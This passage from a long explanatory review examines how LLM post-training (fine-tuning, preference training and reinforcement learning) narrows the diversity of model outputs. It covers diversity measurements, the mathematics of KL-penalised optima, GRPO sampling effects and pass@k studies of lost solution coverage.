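The next table shows how much semantic diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full routes lose diversity at different stages but end at similar levels. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model, yet it has lost less diversity than Think after SFT, so its second round of fine-tuning must have restored some. The median recovery was 40% of what the first round removed. DPO then removed much of the restored diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes mainly to the training data, though the order of training may also have contributed.

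The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a judging model preferred the post-trained stories in 97% of comparisons. Lexical diversity rose, however. On stories, it went from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would conclude that post-training made the stories far more varied. Part of the rise may be because base models tend to repeat text within an answer.

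Logical diversity fell less. On questions about contested values, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's more often agreed. Contradictions could mean that a model can represent several views or that it is inconsistent, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

The shared sampling settings don't explain the losses. They reduced the base model's semantic diversity by 11% on average compared with its recommended settings, so using the recommended settings for the base model would have widened the gap between it and the other models.

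The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of them had hardly improved on its accuracy. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, against 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, which went through the full post-training routes. The RL-Zero result is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would affect diversity if it improved a model as much as the full routes did.

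Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without writing out its reasoning. Diversity stayed low or fell further in mathematics and programming, but semantic diversity in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summary result contradicts their conclusion that the change recovered no diversity. However, the summaries also became worse, and the judging model preferred them to a reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the extra variety may have been in bad summaries.

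### Removed errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tests with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones, to separate the removal of errors from the loss of good answers. If diversity falls overall but not among correct answers, training has mainly removed errors. If it falls by the same amount in both, training has made the correct answers themselves less varied.

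The share of real narrowing was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and under 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. On the three mathematics tests, it was 57% to 64%. The table below gives a rough check of these shares, using the averages in the paper's appendix for the final Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

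| Test | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
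| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Most of these shares are close to the published ones or somewhat higher, which could come from a different way of averaging. The exception is MBPP, where the published share of real narrowing is 38% but the averages give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, the paper may have the two parts reversed. If so, the contrast between mathematics and programming largely disappears, and only HumanEval stands out.

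HumanEval is also the least reliable of the six. The base model succeeded on only 1.6% of attempts, or about 42 of 2,624. It solved about 23 of the 164 problems at least once, and the calculation can only include problems with two or more correct answers. The base model did much better on MBPP, at 24%, so many of its HumanEval failures may have been due to formatting. The under-10% figure shows that nearly all its variety on this test was among failed programs, but it is very weak evidence about the range of working programs the model could write.

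Even on the other tests, the two models' correct answers come from partly different problems. On geometry, the base model got 20% of its first answers right and Think got about 50%, so many of Think's correct answers are to harder problems. It would be fairer to compare only problems that both models solved several times.

Correct MBPP programs became more alike in structure after post-training. The average difference between their syntax trees (from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common) fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, the difference barely changed for Instruct and fell from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think. Syntax trees are an imperfect measure of method, because two programs can have different trees and still use the same idea.

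Karouzos and colleagues argue that variety among correct answers also determines how much a model gains from majority voting, in which a program takes the most common of the 16 final answers. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. They found the same pattern on algebra, where two models had equal accuracy but the more varied one gained 15 points and the other 7. But voting counts only final answers, so five different routes to the correct answer count the same as one route repeated five times. Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from each other, so the variety that helps is probably among the wrong answers.

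The study has other limits. All its models have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, and the main comparison uses a single temperature. Several tests, including HumanEval and IFEval, overlap with the post-training data. Most importantly for entrenchment, Karouzos and colleagues deleted Think's written reasoning before measuring anything. If the model tried three methods in its reasoning and then wrote up the usual one, they recorded only that one.

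### Jokes, random numbers and metaphors

The concern about uniformity is older for requests with no single right answer. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation. They found that RLHF reduced variety in both wording and meaning, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). That result shaped the debate for some time, but it concerns 7-billion-parameter models and an older training recipe.

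West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions at two sizes. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7 and the base models favoured it much more weakly, which suggests that post-training exaggerated an existing preference. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models spread their choices more evenly but usually avoided repeats. A random sequence of ten would normally contain repeats, as the base models' sequences did.

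West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply. The only safe strategy against such an opponent is to be unpredictable. Each model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. The larger base model scored −15, and Meta's own post-trained version scored −50. In a hiding game, the same two models scored 51 and −38. Few users will face an opponent that can read a model's probabilities, but the scores reflect how predictable the models had become. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while the post-trained models' poems tended to be more pleasant.

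All these tasks reward variety directly, so they test narrowing well, but they are a poor way to judge whether narrowing hurts problem solving, where one good method may be enough.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tried to count differences that a user would care about. The researchers treated two answers as distinct if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the pairs held back for testing. Out of ten answers to each request, such as "Tell me a riddle", GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct ones on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8.

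Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 6.7 distinct answers, compared with 3.2 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the small model's answers were worse, and it scored lower on a measure that combines novelty with quality (2.8 against 3.4). Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most models. This compares eight people with one model asked repeatedly, and one person asked ten times for a favourite riddle would probably repeat it too. Still, a model that serves millions of people arguably ought to vary as much as a crowd.

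The largest of these studies, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

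Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to different requests are a weak baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with the same request but different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

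The dispute also covers the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers. Rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, rivers appeared in about 80%. The two-cluster description was wrong, and the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than it suggested. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

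*NoveltyBench* and *Artificial Hivemind* show that chat models repeat themselves and one another. Neither paper compares the models with their base versions, and *Artificial Hivemind* does not settle the cause of the repetition. The smaller study by West and Potts is better evidence about the effect of post-training.

### Could there be more good answers in total?

Some researchers reply that variety without quality has little value. Karouzos and colleagues cite Thom Lake and colleagues (2025) for the view that the apparent loss of variety is mostly quality control. Shypula and colleagues made this objection testable by measuring variety only among answers that meet a quality standard.

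The main test used 108 open-ended programming requests that described the form of the input and let the model choose what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any input. Neither check needed a human or model judge. For creative writing, a language model scored the stories' quality and similarity.

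Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than base and SFT models on quality-adjusted diversity in both programming and creative writing. But among valid programs alone, those from the preference-trained models were less varied. These models scored higher overall in programming because many more of their programs were valid.

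A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and all 20 do different things. A post-trained model also writes 100 programs, of which 90 run, but those 90 do only 40 different things. The post-trained model produces twice as many distinct working programs, even though some of them are repeated and none of the base model's are. Which model is better depends on how many programs the user samples and how much work it takes to check them. If the user can run thousands of programs and easily discard the failures, the base model may catch up.

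As printed, the pairwise formula for programs gives full credit to any pair in which one program runs and the other fails. A large batch in which half the programs fail and the rest are all equivalent would therefore score about 0.5, despite containing only one distinct valid program. Shypula and colleagues also define a simpler count of distinct valid programs, which avoids this problem, but they prefer the pairwise version because the count depends on how many valid programs there are to compare.

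Their study casts more doubt on whether narrowing is a problem in practice than on whether it happens. Users who want ten decent story ideas may well get more from a post-trained model than from its base model. Someone looking for an unusual solution cares more about variety among the answers that work, and on that measure the programming result agrees with the Olmo 3 study.

### The first two premises

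The first premise, that post-training narrows output, is well supported for meaning by comparisons that include the base version in two families of open models. It doesn't hold for wording, which can become more varied, and it holds only weakly for the RL-Zero models. Controlled training also supports the premise. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that SFT, RLHF and DPO towards one side of a value disagreement all made that side dominate the model's default answers. Whether the model can still argue the other side on request is a separate question.

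The evidence supports a weaker form of the second premise, which is that narrowing removes good solutions as well as errors. Correct answers became more alike on instruction following, mathematics, and at least one of the two programming tests. In Shypula and colleagues' experiment, working programs varied less in what they did. But most of this evidence measures similarity between texts. On GSM8K, the Vendi score for correct answers fell from 1.7 in the base model to 1.3 in Think, which could mean that a method became rare or that the model began writing up the same method in a standard way. To tell which, someone would have to read the solutions and label the key step in each.

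Sixteen samples are also too few to justify the word "removes". If a model still uses a method in 2% of its attempts, a batch of 16 will miss it 72% of the time.

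## Why post-training narrows what a model produces

Suppose a base model solves a problem by approach A in 9% of its samples and by approach B in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 90%. Any useful training will reduce the 90%. The possible causes of narrowing differ in how they affect B, which starts with a tenth of the correct answers.

### Copying a few teachers

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p(y) over the example answers y. If the examples for a prompt follow a distribution d, the loss equals the entropy of d plus the KL divergence between d and the model's distribution. The entropy of d doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match d, whatever the base model did. If 98 of every 100 example solutions use A, a well-fitted model will use A about 98% of the time.

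Many training sets have only one example per prompt. Dierking and colleagues point out that the loss for such a prompt is smallest when the model assigns that one answer a probability of 1. A real model has to fit millions of prompts at once, so it mostly learns what their answers have in common.

Answers from a few teacher models have a lot in common. The Think version of Olmo 3 was trained on answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think the similarity of those answers explains the model's steep loss of diversity during SFT. A teacher model tends to reuse certain phrasings and methods, so copying its answers should reduce variety in both wording and approach.

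SFT can also widen a model's output, depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that fine-tuning can move both kinds towards the target. Olmo 3 is consistent with this, because the Instruct version's second round of SFT restored some of the variety lost in the first. The sources for that round included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all from OpenAI, so the new teachers were not especially varied. The new examples also left out written reasoning and added new kinds of task. A cleaner test of whether more teachers increase variety would keep the prompts and the number of examples the same and change only how many models wrote the answers.

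Post-training can create extremely strong preferences. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), over 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. For some prompts, the gap in logits was more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the problem to post-training for instruction following, which usually combines SFT with preference training, so the result doesn't single out copying as the cause.

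### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Write p_ref(y) for an answer's probability under the reference model. For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, and of some RLVR, is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)].

Now define p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[p\*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

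J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p\*(y)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. Perfect training would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale.

In the example, let β be 0.1 and the reward for wrong answers be 0. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a reward of 0.8 multiplies it by e⁸, or about 3,000.

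| Case | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| A and B both earn 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |
| A earns 1, B earns 0.8 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.04% |

With equal rewards, A and B keep their ratio of 9 to 1. If A's reward is 0.2 higher, the ratio becomes about 67 to 1. B is still slightly more common than it was before training, but its share of the correct answers has fallen from 10% to 1.5%.

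In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that the objective often specifies a narrow distribution, so better optimisation would not prevent narrowing. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers are equally likely before training and one earns 0.1 more reward, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even slight differences in reward therefore put almost all the probability on the highest-reward answer.

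Their claim also covers answers with equal rewards, where it is more debatable. They count a distribution as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If A and B earn the same reward and B starts out a thousand times rarer, B stays a thousand times rarer at the optimum, however small β is. This is a serious drawback in a method meant to find new solutions, but post-training hasn't reduced B's share of the correct answers. It has preserved a narrowness that was already in the base model.

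*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because no answer's probability ever reaches zero. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define "collapse" differently. In practice, an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly never be sampled.

Researchers also disagree about the form of the penalty. The usual one, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and is reputed to preserve all of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this choice, while GX-Chen and colleagues think it matters less than β and the rewards. They derive the forward-KL optimum as β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with unequal rewards,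 this leaves B at about 0.5%, less than the 1.5% under reverse KL. When β is 0.001, it leaves B at about 0.005%, while reverse KL leaves practically nothing. So forward KL doesn't reliably protect B, although it preserves much more of B than reverse KL does when the penalty is weak.

The objective can narrow a model's wording, its approach to problems, or both, depending on which differences between answers change the reward. A program that checks only the final number gives every correct answer the same reward, so at the optimum the objective should not narrow the wording or approach of correct answers. A reward model that gives neatly laid-out answers higher scores will narrow wording, and it will also narrow approach if some methods are harder to lay out neatly.

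Unreliable methods are a special case. If B gives the right answer four times out of five, its average reward is 0.8, but each correct answer still gets a reward of 1. Training can favour B's correct answers over its failures, in which case B would end at about 8% rather than 1.5%.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Rewards can also differ between equally good answers if human raters prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and links it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. The paper models the reward as the answer's true quality plus α ln p_ref(y), where p_ref(y) is the base model's probability of the answer, used as a measure of familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias.

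Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the power is 2, the ratio of A to B goes from 9:1 to 81:1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. When an answer's log-probability was one standard deviation higher, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

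One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign the better one a higher probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some preference for probable text is good judgment.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, though the data support the direction of the bias. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 into the formula without converting it, with a β of 0.1, gives a power of 6.7, which would turn a ratio of 9 to 1 into more than two million to one. Converting the estimate for a 200-token answer gives a power of about 1.03, which barely changes the ratio.

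Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four more preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. These comparisons don't control for correctness. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the judgments, so the bias there can't come directly from human raters.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preference, as a judge, for predictable writing. Using post-trained models as judges could create a feedback loop if they preferred predictable writing more strongly than base models do, so this finding makes such a loop less likely.

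Typicality bias should reduce variety in wording most directly, because it acts on the probability of a particular text. It can also affect the choice of approach, by favouring a method with one standard write-up over a method that people explain in hundreds of different ways, since no single explanation of the second method is highly probable.

The evidence on wording fits this explanation poorly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Its lexical diversity rose from 0.41 to about 0.50, while its semantic diversity fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19. Olmo 3's lexical diversity on stories rose similarly. If typicality bias were the main cause of the narrowing in these models, their wording should have become less varied too.

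The timing of the diversity loss is also evidence against typicality bias as the main cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of poems written by successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before any preference training, although DPO then nearly halved the remaining diversity. Typicality bias could explain the first drop only if it had also influenced the choice of SFT examples.

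### Rare approaches in small groups

Training can narrow a model's output more than the formula for the optimum predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. At the optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio. But in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model came to produce only one of the two numbers. Most of those runs ended on 1, which the model had favored before this training, and the rest on 2.

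A strong initial preference for 1 might make the runs that ended on 1 look collapsed even at the exact optimum, but it can't explain the runs that ended on 2. Those runs suggest that chance, which enters through sampling, played a part.

A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it doesn't reinforce an approach that none of the sampled answers used.

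In the example, 53% of groups of eight contain at least one answer that uses approach A, while 92% contain none that uses B (0.99⁸). Whenever training reinforces A in one of those groups without B, B becomes slightly less likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

When B appears, it gets a comparatively large boost, so its gains and losses should roughly cancel out over very many groups. But a run of groups without B makes it rarer, so it appears in fewer later groups. Once B has fallen to 0.1%, it is absent from more than 99% of groups of eight. Rare gene variants disappear from small populations in much the same way.

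Sampling noise affects both rare phrases and rare methods. Methods are probably at more risk, since a phrase can turn up in answers to thousands of questions while an unusual method may suit only a few. If noise is an important cause, repeated runs should lose different phrases and methods, and runs with larger groups should lose less. The 1-or-2 experiment supports the first prediction. A good test of the second would vary the group size in ordinary GRPO while holding the total number of samples constant.

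### When common answers get larger updates

Even without sampling noise, training can favour whatever is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner with one adjustable score for each outcome and softmax probabilities. Training changes the scores continuously in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i and aᵢ for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The log of the ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

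d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probabilities on the right increase the more common outcome's lead. At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.1, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.9. A's term is 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B's is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so A's lead over B grows even though the two are equally good.

Treating all wrong answers as one outcome, the equation can be solved for the whole course of training.

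| Accuracy | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9.0% | 1.0% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 25 to 1 |
| 90% | 88.8% | 1.2% | 73 to 1 |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 238 to 1 |

At the KL-penalised optimum, the same two approaches, again with equal rewards, finished at 90% and 10%. The difference matters when developers switch off the KL penalty, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Any error-free mix of A and B then earns the maximum reward, so the final mix depends on how training proceeds.

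A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards 9 to 1, so the equation can't hold for the full penalised objective. Sinha and colleagues say it holds even with the penalty, but elsewhere they more accurately describe the penalty as opposing collapse. With a small β the pull is weak, and training may stop long before it takes effect.

The equation is also specific to the simplified learner. The paper's abstract describes a different rule, in which the ratio changes only with the difference in reward, so A and B would stay at 9 to 1. In a language model, billions of shared parameters determine each answer's probability, so the figures in the table show a tendency rather than a forecast.

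An earlier post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributed the narrowing to the way training computes its updates. It proposed a rule that gives each action a finite amount of reinforcement and stops reinforcing it once the network correctly predicts its value.

Sinha and colleagues propose a correction called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability, estimated from how often the outcome appears in the group. Suppose a group of eight has six correct answers by A, one by B and one wrong answer. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct answer the same advantage, so A gets six times as much total reinforcement as B. With the correction, each A answer gets a reward of 1/(6/8), or about 1.33, and the B answer gets 1/(1/8), or 8. The group's average reward is 2, so training makes A less likely and B more likely.

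With the correction, the simplified learner ends up giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. A and B would each reach 50% if their rewards were equal, or about 56% and 44% if A earned 1 and B earned 0.8. A lower limit on the estimated frequency keeps one rare answer from dominating an update.

They tested the correction on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and scored the trained model by the share of all valid answers it found.

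| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Working out possible causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, but they don't prove the theory about common answers, since a bonus for rare answers would increase variety no matter what had reduced it. The results also varied with group size. On the causal task, the corrected method found only 18% of the valid answers with groups of four, hardly more than ordinary GRPO. With the highest of the three frequency limits tested, it found 42% with groups of eight, 44% with 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64. The poor result with groups of four fits the argument about sampling noise, but the results for larger groups show no clear trend.

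A grid experiment separates the two causes better. Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to the easier one and only 7 to the harder one. GRPO found both early in training, then went to the easier one nearly every time, while the corrected version kept visiting both. Since GRPO had already found the harder destination, a failure to find it can't explain why it was lost. Sampling noise alone would sometimes favour the harder destination, but GRPO settled on the one that was more common at the start.

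This effect can favour anything that starts out common, so it should reduce variety in both wording and approach. The correction protects only the differences that the program counts as separate outcomes. A program that compared final answers would count both routes to the sum of the primes below 20 as one outcome. Similarly, in the grid experiment, the corrected learner kept both destinations but settled on a few of the paths to each. Protecting variety in methods would require a way to label each solution by the method it uses.

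### Falling entropy during RLVR

Researchers often describe narrowing during RLVR as a collapse in entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. In the 1-or-2 task, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model is equally likely to give either number, and zero when it always gives the same one. GX-Chen and colleagues tracked entropy over 500 training steps, and the ordinary runs that settled on a single number lost essentially all of it.

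In most tasks, a fall in entropy is harder to interpret because wrong answers also contribute to entropy. Suppose the wrong answers in the example, which make up 90% of the outputs, are ninety different answers at 1% each. Entropy starts at 4.4, as much as 82 equally likely answers would give. At the penalised optimum with equal rewards, it falls to 0.33, the equivalent of 1.4 answers, although A and B keep their ratio of 9 to 1.

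Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted distinct final answers to track the loss of variety during RLVR on mathematics problems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and drew the same number of samples from each model before RLVR for comparison. The models produced fewer distinct answers during training than before it.

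The drop appeared both on questions the models had learned to answer and on questions for which every sample so far had been wrong. In GRPO, a group with no correct answers provides no learning signal from the reward, because every answer in it receives the same reward. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, presumably because the same parameters produce the answers to both.

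None of the calculations for A and B can explain this, because they treat each question separately. The count also doesn't show whether approaches disappeared, since one method can lead to many different wrong answers. But a model that has become more predictable on a question it has never solved is less likely to reach an unusual correct answer by chance.

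## Whether reinforcement learning loses solutions the base model could find

If RLVR makes a model more predictable even on questions it has never solved, it could shrink the model's solution coverage, the set of problems it can solve at least once in a given number of attempts. This would not show up in ordinary test scores, which measure how often a single answer is right. Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether coverage shrinks, and much of the argument is about how to measure it.

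### Pass@k

That measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average pass@k over a test is the share of its problems we should expect the model to solve within k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time. After RLVR, it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other.

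| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 49% |
| 13 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is six times the base model's. The base model does better from 14 attempts (k = 14) onward, because it eventually solves both problems while the trained model only ever solves one.

In practice, p is unknown. Researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent answers are a fair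 sample of k. Using c/n for p in the simpler formula gives 44% in this example, and that method's estimates are too low on average.

When k equals n, there is only one set of answers to average over, so each problem scores either 1 or 0. This makes a pass@k curve noisy at the largest values of k, which are the ones people are arguing about.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k curves for open models before and after RLVR. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six tests ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US competition. Other experiments covered programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

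The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the paper's curves show the base models overtaking them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, models from two stronger training recipes started up to 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

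Those comparisons used models from several developers. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | First answer right | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. This is better evidence than the crossing curves, since only the length of training changes from row to row.

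Yue and colleagues overstate the results in their tables when they write in their summary that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on the 821 problems, three of the six trained models slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier test, all six exceeded it, by up to 1.2 points.

They also claim that every line of reasoning the trained model uses already exists in the base model. The trained model solved almost no problems that the base model didn't. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a subset of 51 programming problems, the trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

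The other evidence for this claim is weaker. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over an answer's tokens, so a low value means that the base model gives those tokens high probability on average. But perplexity can be low even if the base model would almost never produce a step that the solution depends on. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

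Falling entropy explains part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with larger groups of sampled answers also helped a little, as one would expect if small groups miss rare approaches. But that run used more samples in total and stopped early, so group size may not be the reason.

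### Solutions gained and lost

A model that gains 50 problems and loses 50 has the same average pass@k as one that hasn't changed, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it within the allowed attempts, and as lost if only the starting model did. In most comparisons the limit was between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, though it was 256 for OLMo 2.

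| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by starting model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,563 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,771 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,771 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,441 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,497 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 865 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner | 7 billion | 785 | 3 | 4 |

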